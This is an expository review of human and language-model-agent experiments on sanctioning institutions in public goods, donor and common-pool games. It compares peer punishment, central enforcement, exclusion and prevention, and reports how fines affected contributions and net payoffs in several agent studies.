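# Which sanctioning institutions keep populations of language model agents cooperative

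## The problem a sanctioning institution has to solve

A sanctioning institution is a set of rules about who may penalise or reward whom, for what, and with whose resources. Fishing villages, trade unions and states all have them, and economists have studied small ones in the laboratory for decades. Developers now need them for groups of language model agents, programs in which a language model acts repeatedly, based on a prompt and a record of past events. These agents often share tools, budgets and work. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* calls what they share artificial commons. It lists free riding, over-extraction and cascades of punishment among the likely failures, and warns that agents that behave well individually can still do harm as a group.

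Human groups in laboratory games often cooperate when members can punish those who give little, but often fail to cooperate when the punishment falls on those who give most. Researchers established both findings in the same game, and we need that game before we can ask whether either finding holds for agents.

### The public goods game

Each of n members receives y tokens and decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the earnings of member i in one round as

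πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), where 0 < a < 1 < na

Here gᵢ is the member's own contribution and a is the marginal return, the amount each member receives for every token anyone contributes. Because a is below 1, a member loses 1 − a on each token they contribute, whatever the others do. Because na is above 1, the group as a whole receives more than the token contributed. Members who care only about their own tokens therefore contribute nothing, and a group of such members ends up with less than if they had all contributed.

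In an example with four members, each has 20 tokens and the marginal return is 0.4, which is equivalent to multiplying the pot by 1.6. A free rider contributes little or nothing and still takes a share. In this example, the free rider contributes nothing.

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
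| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, do the same calculation for their participants' game. The parameters recur across the field. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used them with 16 groups of students around the world. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, and *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used them with language model agents, so the same calculation applies to both people and agents.

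A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a shared computing budget, poses the opposite problem. The stock exists from the start, and agents do harm by taking too much rather than giving too little. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast between its own public goods game and GovSim, a simulation in which language model agents harvest a shared resource. The difference matters to the designer of an institution because a system can refuse an excessive withdrawal when an agent requests it, but has nothing to refuse when an agent fails to contribute.

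### The price of deterrence

The lone free rider in the table earns 44 tokens instead of 32. This gain of 12 is the same whatever the others do, because a player gains 0.6 tokens for each of the 20 they keep instead of contributing.

Under peer punishment, members pay from their own earnings to reduce another member's. Herrmann and colleagues let each participant see the others' contributions and then assign up to ten points to each of them. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, so the fine-to-fee ratio is 3 to 1. Four points take 12 tokens and leave the free rider with 32, the same as contributing would have earned. A fifth point leaves 29, so free riding earns less than contributing.

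These numbers are specific to this version of the game. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each point removed ten percent of the target's earnings, and each additional point cost the punisher more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the multiplier of 1.6 and the 3-to-1 fines but used seven agents. When all seven share one pot, the marginal return is about 0.23 and free riding gains about 15.4 tokens, so it takes six points to make free riding unprofitable.

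Deterrence also depends on the difference between the fines that free riders and contributors can expect. If members notice free riding only half the time, the fine must rise from four points to eight to cancel the gain on average. If members fine each contributor two points by mistake or out of spite, they must fine a free rider six to make the two choices equally profitable.

### Who buys the points

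Somebody has to pay for those five points. The three contributors have 24 tokens each. If one of them buys all five points, that member drops to 19 while the other two keep their 24. If the fine leads the free rider to contribute 20 tokens in the next round, each of the three earns 8 tokens more than before, whether or not they paid for the fine. With only one round left, the punisher gains 3 tokens overall and the other two gain 8 each.

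Each member therefore prefers that the others buy the punishment points. Economists call this second-order free riding, which means cooperating but leaving others to pay for punishment. Because of it, letting members punish each other may not solve the original free-riding problem.

How serious the difficulty is depends on how the target responds. In Fehr and Gächter's analysis, selfish and fully rational members would never punish in the last round, because they could not recover the fee later. Without the threat of a fine, nobody would contribute in that round, and the same reasoning rules out punishment and contributions in every earlier round. (Their human participants paid to punish anyway, even strangers they would never meet again.) Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, instead assumes that free riders start contributing once fines make free riding the worse choice. With the numbers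 of the four-member game, his formula gives a return of 2 tokens for every token spent on fines. One token buys a fine of 3, which offsets the net cost of contributing 5 tokens, and those 5 tokens return 2 to the punisher. A lone punisher can therefore make a profit. Once a single punisher is enough, members still do better when someone else pays, so Roberts expects a mixture of punishers and bystanders rather than a collapse. His result requires enough remaining rounds and a target that changes course.

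### Other ways to arrange it

Peer punishment leaves enforcement to whoever volunteers. The main alternatives change who pays, or do away with the fine:

- Central enforcement gives detection and penalties to one authority. The members may fund it, or the operator may build it into the system. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, tested a leader who punishes with money that followers choose to pay in. Since they may also choose not to, second-order free riding can come back at that stage.
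- Reward means paying to raise another member's earnings. In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues a reward costs one token and adds one, so it destroys nothing. But members have to keep paying for as long as they want the incentive, whereas nobody needs to buy fines once everyone contributes.
- Exclusion shuts the free rider out of the pot. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the three contributors in the example now earn 32 each and the outsider has only the 20 tokens they kept. This needs a benefit that the group is able to withhold.
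- Prevention stops a harmful action from taking effect, as when software rejects a withdrawal above a quota. It does not depend on deterring anyone, though somebody must be able to specify the harmful action in advance.

Any of these can come from outside or from the members themselves, who may vote for a rule or choose to join a group that has it.

### How a sanction reaches a language model agent

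In a typical experiment, a controlling program gives each agent a text containing the rules, the agent's own past decisions and earnings, and what the others contributed. The model returns a decision, which in Bin Tareaf's set-up is one structured action per call. The program computes everyone's payoff from these decisions, adds the results to the record and calls the models again. A run is one complete game played by one group.

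The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during a run. Developers could train the model on the outcome afterwards, but a fine does not change the weights during the run. The agent also does not take home less money, as a fined human participant does. A fine of 15 tokens changes a number in the text given to the model, and it changes behaviour only if the model makes a different decision with that number in the text. In most of these games, the fine does not reduce what the agent can spend in the next round, because every member receives a new 20 tokens each round.

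A sanction can therefore work through what the agent reads or through what it is able to do. Exclusion and prevention largely work by limiting what the agent can do. For example, a rejected withdrawal stays rejected however the model interprets the rejection. Fines and rewards depend on how the model responds to the text describing them.

One problem is that agents can forget past sanctions. In a 15-round game, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed each agent its own decisions and results from the previous five rounds. By round 8, an agent fined in round 2 no longer saw that fine in its history, though a person would probably still remember it.

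The wording of a prompt can also affect cooperation. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The phrasing of a penalty may therefore matter as much as its size.

Agents may also not adjust during a run at all. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested agents built on the Qwen 2.5 family of open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Human contributions in the public goods game usually decline over the rounds, but those of Teo's agents stayed flat or rose. The agents also kept contributing in the last round, even though the prompt had told them it was the last. These are small models by current standards, and stronger ones may well behave differently. But an agent that doesn't adjust during a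 run could respond to the announcement of a punishment rule in its prompt and then ignore the fines themselves. Roberts's calculation would fail for such an agent, since the punisher gets the fee back only if the target changes its behaviour. A rise in contributions after someone adds a punishment rule is therefore weak evidence that the punishment itself caused the rise.

### Contributions and net payoff

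Contributions are the obvious measure of success, and the one that studies report most readily. Net payoff, meaning earnings after subtracting the cost of giving and receiving punishment, can move the other way. In the four-member game with 3-to-1 fines, the average member's net payoff per round is

20 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (average number of points each member buys)

The 4 is there because each point costs the punisher one token and the target three, and nobody receives those tokens. If each member buys one point per round, the institution must raise the average contribution by almost 7 tokens for the group to break even. At three points per member per round, punishment would cancel the whole gain from moving a group from no contributions to full contributions.

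In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had groups of three people play 50 rounds in which each member contributed either all 20 tokens or none, at a marginal return of 0.5. In some groups, the public record had a 10 percent chance of showing a real contribution as no contribution. Adding 3-to-1 punishment in those groups raised the average contribution from 4.04 to 9.60 tokens but lowered the average net payoff from 22.02 to 19.10. We can estimate that the extra contributions were worth about 2.8 tokens per member per round, while fines and fees took away about 5.8. The rise in contributions is well established (p = 0.004). The fall in net payoff is less certain, since it was not significant in a simple test on group averages (p = 0.319). When records were accurate, members bought fewer than half as many punishment points, and net payoff was slightly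 higher with punishment than without it, though that difference could also be due to chance.

Errors of this kind waste tokens on the wrong targets, and Ambrus and Greiner found that members who were fined despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, attribute the usual lack of a net gain from peer punishment to its cost and its occasional use against the wrong people.

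The length of the game matters too, because enforcement tends to lower group earnings early and raise them later. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the option to punish lowered group earnings by roughly 40 percent in the first period, but by the tenth and last period it had raised them by about 20 percent in groups whose membership stayed the same. Researchers who stop a study after a few rounds can therefore reject an institution that would have raised earnings later.

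The right measure for a population of agents depends on what the tokens stand for. If they stand for computing time or money, fines that nobody collects are a real loss, so net payoff is the right measure. If they are only entries in a ledger and the operator wants the contributed work, contributions are closer to what matters, though the operator still pays for every extra model call in which agents decide whom to punish.

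## Deciding whether members should punish each other: the human evidence

Peer punishment is the easiest sanctioning institution to add to a group because it needs no authority or vote. In experiments with people, it fairly consistently raises contributions. It is much less clear whether it also raises net payoff, and most research since 2000 has been about when the extra contributions are worth the cost of the fines.

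### From the first experiments to a standard result

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran one of the first laboratory tests of peer punishment. Participants harvested from a common-pool resource and could pay to fine one another, and some groups could talk face to face first. Fines without talk helped little because the cost of the fines used up the gains. Groups that could talk did much better, and groups that talked and then agreed on their own sanctioning rule did best.

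The same people met in every round, did not know when the game would end, and could learn who had done what. Fehr and Gächter pointed out that even a selfish member might profit from punishing under those conditions, since a fine could make a known free rider cooperate in later rounds. They designed their own experiment to remove that motive. The 112 students who took part in Zurich knew that each game lasted exactly ten rounds. The screen listed the other members' contributions in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation. In some sessions, groups of four stayed together for all ten rounds, while in others the experimenters drew new groups every round. Everyone played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without.

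| Groups | Option to punish | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same four members | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same four members | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New members each round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New members each round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

The figures are tokens out of 20. The decline without punishment is typical. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which people began by contributing 40 to 60 percent of their tokens, and 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the last round. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001) repeated the experiment in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* and again saw contributions rise sharply with punishment.

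Some of the effect came before anyone had paid a fine. In sessions that started without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced it, when members knew the rule but had not yet seen it used, and then kept climbing. Members also usually gave more after being fined. In the fixed groups, Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in which a member who had held something back was fined, and in 89 percent of them that member gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the changing groups the share was 78 percent. These percentages probably overstate the effect of the fine itself, because someone who gave unusually little in one round would often give more in the next anyway.

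The difference between fixed and changing groups seems to come from coordination. By the last round, 82.5 percent of members in fixed groups contributed everything, so each group had in effect settled on a standard. Changing groups never settled on one, and their members' most common contribution, 15 tokens, made up only 14 percent of choices. Fixed groups also recovered the cost of enforcement sooner, earning more with punishment than without it from round 4 onward. Changing groups did so only in the last two rounds.

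Fehr and Gächter argue that people pay to fine strangers they will not meet again because they are angry. Their participants reported strong negative emotions towards free riders, and the emotions were stronger the less the free rider gave. A threat from an angry person is credible even when carrying it out is a waste of money. The human results may not transfer to a population of agents if nothing in that population makes threats credible as anger does.

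### The price of a fine and the size of the group

The higher contributions that come with punishment have seldom meant higher earnings. *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reviewed eight earlier experiments. Punishment lowered the average payoff in four of them, including those by Ostrom and colleagues and by Fehr and Gächter (2002). It made no significant difference in three and raised the average payoff in only one.

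Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, ran ten-round games in which one token spent on punishment took one, two, three or four tokens from the target. Contributions rose with each increase in this fine-to-fee ratio. At high ratios, almost everybody contributed and groups ended up better off. Below a certain ratio, contributions decayed just as they do without punishment, and the option to punish could leave groups worse off. Egas and Riedl also varied the price and impact of fines, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis list Egas and Riedl's experiment among those in which group earnings were often lower with punishment.

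A threshold of this kind is what the calculation by Roberts would lead one to expect. With r for the fine-to-fee ratio and a for the marginal return, the punisher's return on each token spent is

r × a / (1 − a)

With a marginal return of 0.4, a punisher recovers the cost of a fine within one round of better behaviour if r, the ratio of the fine to that cost, is above 1.5. At 1 to 1, the punisher recovers it only if the target keeps contributing for more than one round.

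The same formula shows why punishment is harder to sustain in large groups. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 while the group grows, each member's share of a contributed token shrinks. With 3-to-1 fines, the return on a token spent on punishment falls from 2 in a group of four to about 0.9 in a group of seven and about 0.26 in a group of twenty, where the ratio would have to reach 11.5 to 1 for a lone punisher to break even in one round. In the experiments reported in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, Xu and colleagues found that punishment loses much but not all of its effect when the marginal return shrinks as the group grows. A developer who adds agents without raising the multiplier in proportion should expect the same difficulty.

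### The length of play

Most of these games lasted about ten rounds, so the early losses from enforcement weigh heavily in their results. Engelmann and Nikiforakis summarise a 2008 argument by Gächter, Renner and Sefton that members need fewer fines as cooperation spreads, so a long enough game should end with a net gain. Gächter and his co-authors compared games of 10 and 50 rounds, and found that groups with punishment earned more than groups without it only in the 50-round games.

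Even 50 rounds do not guarantee that a group gains from punishment. Ambrus and Greiner's groups with unreliable records played that many and kept spending heavily on fines. A longer game helps if punishment becomes rare, which requires that members mostly fine the right people and that those people change their behavior.

### Winners don't punish

The best-known challenge to peer punishment comes from a two-player experiment by Dreber and colleagues, who recruited 104 participants from colleges around Boston. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another. Cooperating cost one unit and gave the partner two, or three in a second version. Defecting took one unit from the partner. In half of the sessions, players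 had a third option, paying one unit to make the partner lose four.

Adding the option to punish raised the share of cooperative decisions from 21.2 to 52.4 percent in the first version and from 43.0 to 59.7 percent in the second. Average payoffs did not change significantly, because a few punishments cancelled out the gains from greater cooperation. In the first version, each act of cooperation adds one unit to the two players' total, each defection adds nothing, and each punishment destroys five. Players punished in 7.6 percent of their decisions, so the average gain was about 0.14 units per decision with punishment and 0.21 without it. In the second version, where cooperation creates twice as much, the gain was about 0.90 with punishment and 0.86 without it.

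The paper's title refers to individuals. Players who punished more earned less, and in the first version none of the five highest earners ever punished. To check whether the punishers had simply met worse partners, Dreber and colleagues compared what players did right after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish.

In groups, second-order free riding means that punishers will earn less than bystanders even when punishment has made the group richer. The finding about individuals is therefore weaker evidence against letting members punish each other than it looks. The finding about average payoffs is more serious, because the pair as a whole gained nothing.

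Players in pairs, however, can respond to defection by defecting themselves, and the only other person this hurts is the defector. In a group of four, a member who stops contributing hurts the two other contributors as much as the free rider. Roberts notes that reciprocity breaks down among more than two players, and targeted fines could fill that gap. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) found that in a two-player game between strong and weak players, defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishment added nothing to this and sometimes provoked retaliation. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to add fines for two agents that work together repeatedly.

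Dreber and colleagues also note that many earlier experiments made retaliation impossible, because members could not tell who had fined them. The natural design for software agents would be a log that names the punisher, which would put a population closer to Dreber and colleagues' game than to Fehr and Gächter's.

### An experiment with 360 conditions

Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange dealt with such conflicting results by pooling the studies in a 2011 meta-analysis, and found that punishment increases cooperation. But an average effect on cooperation does not show whether punishment raises net payoff. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) add in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* that the pooled studies differ in procedure, parameters and participants, often in unspecified ways, and that experiments that found no effect may never have been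 published.

In a single experiment published in *Science* in April 2026, 7,100 online participants made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the marginal return, the price of punishment, and whether members could chat. Each game with punishment was matched with one that was identical except that members could not punish. The first wave tested 320 conditions once each. The second tested 40 new, preregistered conditions with 8 to 12 games each.

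The main measure, normalised efficiency, is net payoff on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything and nobody spends anything on fines or rewards. On average, peer punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of members' tokens in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. It lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

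The estimated effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the second wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one condition and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The true range is likely narrower than this, since Alsobay and colleagues attribute only about 37 percent of the variation between the second wave's estimates to real differences between conditions, and the rest to sampling error. There is reasonably good evidence that some real variation exists (p = 0.019 with both waves combined).

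To find out which features matter, the researchers trained statistical models on the first wave and tested them on the second. The models had to predict a game's efficiency with punishment from its features and its efficiency without punishment. The best was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful features, and this one also included combinations of two features. It explained 53 percent of the variance, where 0 means no better than always guessing the first wave's average. The researchers gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 laypeople. The academics' average forecast explained 2 percent and the laypeople's 5 percent, and none of the 553 individuals beat the model. With only 20 pairs of conditions to predict, the size of the model's lead is uncertain, and the confidence interval for its advantage over the academics just includes zero. Still, the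 result suggests that reading the literature and using good judgment may not be a reliable way to choose an institution for agents.

The researchers then shuffled the values of one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | How it changes the effect of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Members can chat | 60% | Chat makes punishment pay more |
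| Tokens start in the pot or in private hands | 18% | Depends on whether members can give part of their tokens |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if members can chat |
| Members can also reward | 4.6% | Rewards make punishment pay more |
| Fine-to-fee ratio | About 0 | No clear effect |

Communication stands out as an influence on how well punishment works. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people who can talk agree on what they expect of each other and divide up the punishing, so they fine some free riders less heavily and overlook fewer of the others. An experiment by Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, fits this account. Groups of ten students played for ten rounds and could exchange written messages, and punishment was more effective when more members joined in. Each group passed on advice or some of its members to the next, and over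 successive generations the groups learned to coordinate their punishment.

Where the tokens start is easier to change than a chat channel. Punishment works better when tokens start in the pot and members must withdraw what they want to keep, provided they can withdraw any amount. If they can only withdraw all or nothing, starting the tokens in the pot makes punishment work worse. Nobody has a good explanation for this reversal, so the result is a poor basis for a design until someone replicates it.

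The last row seems to contradict Nikiforakis and Normann, for whom the ratio was decisive. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more than the mechanics of the fine, or that their model may have fit quirks of the first wave. The outcome measure may also explain part of the difference. A higher ratio deters better but destroys more tokens with each fine, so it can raise contributions much more than net payoff. Nikiforakis and Normann also changed only the ratio, whereas Alsobay and colleagues changed everything at once, which makes a moderate effect of any single feature harder to see. It would be rash to conclude that the ratio doesn't matter, particularly for groups that cannot talk.

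The finding on length also calls for caution, because the longest games here had 30 rounds and Gächter, Renner and Sefton saw a benefit at 50. Chat may produce that benefit sooner than it appears in silent groups.

### Punishment outside the laboratory

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, raised a different kind of objection in a 2012 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He accepted that people in laboratories pay to punish, but doubted that this kind of punishment sustains cooperation elsewhere. In the small societies that anthropologists have described, he found little evidence of individuals who accept a personal loss to punish free riders. People there use gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which put little burden on the punisher. When a community does inflict serious harm on someone, it usually acts together, so that no one bears the burden or the risk of revenge alone.

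In a reply published with the article, Simon Gächter argued that punishment should be rare in a cooperative group because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. The laboratory data are consistent with this. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups did most of their punishing in the early rounds, and when the experimenters removed the option, contributions dropped at once. But the reply only partly answers Guala, because it doesn't explain why the punishment that does occur is mostly collective. On that point, Guala's evidence fits with the importance of communication in the large experiment. Both suggest that people keep the burden of punishing manageable by organising it, and that it is unusual to give isolated volunteers the power to fine.

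### Predictions to check on agents

A developer can test whether these findings hold for language model agents by running the same population with and without fines. The human results lead to the following predictions.

1. Contributions should fall soon after agents lose the option to fine. If they stay high, the threat of fines was not what kept them up. Counting fines cannot settle this, because few fines are compatible both with a strong threat and with no threat at all.
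2. A low contributor who receives a fine should increase its contribution by more than an equally low contributor who escapes one. This comparison removes the problem with Fehr and Gächter's percentages, and agents make it easy, since a developer can copy a run at the moment of the fine and continue it both ways.
3. Some agents should still buy fines in a last round that everyone knows to be the last, as people do. Agents that stop are treating fines purely as an investment.
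4. In groups of four with a marginal return of 0.4 and no messages, 4-to-1 fines should hold contributions up better than 1-to-1 fines. Equal contributions at both prices would suggest that the agents respond to the existence of a punishment rule and ignore its terms.
5. Fines should do more for net payoff when agents can send each other messages, and longer runs should widen that advantage. Testing this takes four versions of the game, with and without fines and with and without messages. If fines help equally in both cases, the strongest human moderator does not transfer.
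6. Fines should lower net payoff wherever agents already contribute most of their tokens. At the 73 percent that people gave without punishment in the large experiment, perfect enforcement could add at most 3.2 tokens per member and round in the four-member game. With 3-to-1 fines, a single point bought per member and round destroys 4.

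## Letting language model agents punish each other

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf let groups of language model agents fine each other in a close copy of Fehr and Gächter's game, and their contributions often went down. The experiment is part of SILICA, a benchmark that compares groups of agents with published human results in five games. Four agents running on the same model each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, with a marginal return of 0.4 on contributions. In one version of the game, they could also fine each other after contributing, and each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from the agent being fined.

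Twelve open-weight models took part, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The only reasoning model completed one run of the basic game, so the results cover the other eleven. Two of these, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never bought a fine, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf could test the effect of punishment in nine models, apparently the remaining nine. In four of them, last-round contributions were significantly lower with punishment than without it, by up to 0.53 of the endowment, or 10.6 tokens. The same option had sharply raised contributions among Fehr and Gächter's students. Teo also had agents play a version with fines and found small declines, whereas contributions in the human data rose by about 12 tokens.

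In the median model, at least one agent bought a fine in 97 percent of runs, and spending on fines averaged 2.5 tokens per agent per round. At that rate, fees and fines together destroy 10 tokens per agent per round. The average contribution would have to rise by almost 17 tokens out of 20 to make up for the loss, so this much punishment would leave almost any group poorer, even if it raised contributions.

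Contributions also fell furthest in the models that spent most on fines. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.84 across the eleven models (p = 0.001). Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. That may well be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, seven of the eleven models come from the Qwen family, so they are not eleven independent cases. Second, agents may also buy more fines because contributions are already falling. Copying runs at the moment of a fine, the test described earlier, would show which causes the other.

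### How much free riding there was to cure

An obvious objection to this result is that punishment had little decline to correct. People in the basic game start by contributing about half their tokens and drift towards zero, but most of Bin Tareaf's agents did not drift towards zero.

| Model | First round | Last round | Room to improve in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
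| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 15.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.4 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.6 | 15.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10.0 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

These are average contributions without punishment, in tokens out of 20. They rose over the ten rounds in seven of the eleven models and fell only in Qwen3-32B. Four models ended within a token of the maximum, so no institution could have raised their final contributions much.

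Only three models ended up contributing half their tokens or less, and one of them, Qwen3-14B, never punished anyone. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both had a serious free-riding problem and fined other agents. Two models are a very small sample for judging whether peer punishment can stop free riding among agents.

The objection explains why contributions did not rise, but not why they fell. A group's contributions can drop by 10.6 tokens only if it would otherwise have contributed at least that much, so the largest drop must have been in one of the models that ended at 15.6 tokens or more without punishment. Qwen3-32B had no contributions left to cut, so it cannot be among the four models whose contributions fell. Punishment therefore most clearly harmed groups that were cooperating well without it.

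Human groups behave differently when contributions are already high. Participants in the large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues also gave most of their tokens without punishment, but fines still raised their contributions while lowering their net payoff on average. A high starting level is thus enough to make punishment wasteful among people, but punishment seems to reduce contributions only among the agents.

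The result is a fairly strong reason not to add peer fines to a group of small models that already cooperates, but it is much weaker evidence about groups that don't. Populations of reasoning models would be a fairer test of fines, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that these models often become free riders in public goods games. Bin Tareaf's study provides little evidence about them because its one reasoning model dropped out and the Qwen3 models ran with their optional reasoning mode switched off.

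### Three commercial models in a donor game

An older experiment with larger models had more mixed results. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Groups of 12 agents, all running on the same model, played a donor game. In each round, one agent in every pair could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. Everyone got richer if everyone gave, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping what it had.

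No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly, and generosity can benefit an agent only through its reputation. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that earlier partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half of the group survives. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies, write their own, and join the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times per model.

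Without fines, the average resources of Claude agents grew over the generations. Gemini agents' resources did not reliably grow, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend some of their resources to take away twice as much from the recipient.

| Model | Share of encounters with a fine | Effect on average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Some increase |
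| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Substantial decrease |

Final resources are counted after deducting the cost of giving and receiving fines, so this compares net payoffs. Claude's gain is therefore more interesting than a rise in contributions would be. It is also the best evidence so far that some language model agents do better when they can punish each other.

The Claude agents hardly ever fined each other, however. Each generation played the game twice, with six encounters per round, for a total of about 7,200 encounters over the five runs. Only about four of these, or 0.06 percent, involved a fine. So few fines can't have destroyed much of the agents' resources or taught the population much. If punishment caused the gain, it must have worked almost entirely as a threat. The prompt also reminded agents that others might punish them, and this reminder could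 have changed their strategies even if no agent had ever imposed a fine.

Chance is another possible explanation. Without punishment, three of the five Claude runs developed cooperation and two did not. The three successful runs started with average donations of 50 to 54 percent and the other two with 44 and 47 percent, so small differences at the start seem to have a large effect on the outcome. Even if all five runs with fines had succeeded, chance alone would put both failures in the group without fines more than a fifth of the time.

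The harm to Gemini is easier to attribute to the fines themselves, because there were roughly a thousand of them. The fines were also unusually damaging because resources here, unlike the tokens in the public goods game, carry over from round to round and double when an agent gives them away. A fine in an early round therefore also prevents later donations that those resources would have made possible.

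Donors in this game already have a cheaper sanction than fines, since they can refuse to give to a recipient with a bad record. Vallinder and Hughes argue that models that cannot sustain cooperation by refusing are unlikely to use fines well. Their results are consistent with this, as are Dreber and colleagues' results for pairs of people. A designer whose agents interact in pairs, with visible records, may not need fines.

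### Favourable results without a control group

Two further studies report that punishment supports cooperation among language model agents. Neither of them compares the same agents with and without it.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, placed agents in a fishing village with a shared lake. The agents knew that they had to eat a certain amount each day and would die if their payoff became negative. They were not told how their catch depended on effort or how fast the stock recovered, and had to work this out from the results. In each round they could fish, name one villager to punish, and propose and vote on a policy for the village. They could also see how well others were doing and learn from successful neighbours. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

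Gupta and colleagues write that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different language models. Their direct evidence about punishment comes from rule-based agents, which follow fixed formulas. These agents exhausted the lake sooner when the researchers switched off punishment in round 15. In the runs with language models, the researchers kept punishment on throughout and removed social learning, the vote on a policy, or both. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, while groups with the vote but no social learning survived for 27.1. This is evidence that a shared rule helps, but the contribution of punishment remains unknown.

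Punishment may also have been free, which would have made cooperation easier to sustain. The parameter table for the simulations sets the penalty at 10 and the cost to the punisher at 0. If the language model agents played with the same values, they gave up nothing to enforce the rule, so second-order free riding could not arise. An operator can create the same conditions in a real system by paying for enforcement, but the outcome would then be weak evidence of how punishment works when members fund it from their own earnings.

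Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, used the diner's dilemma. A group agrees to split a restaurant bill, so each member is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others pay most of the difference. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B sat at two tables of four and ate ten meals. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies:

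- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap dish and punish anyone who does not.
- Moralists do the same, and also punish agents who fail to punish.
- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap dish and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive dish until someone punishes them, and the cheap one from then on.

After each meal, agents could switch to the strategy of an agent that was doing better. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes of strategies under three penalty rules. The reluctant cooperators took over in both mixes when the prompt left the size of the penalty open, but they disappeared when it set the fine-to-fee ratio at 3 to 1 or 6 to 1.

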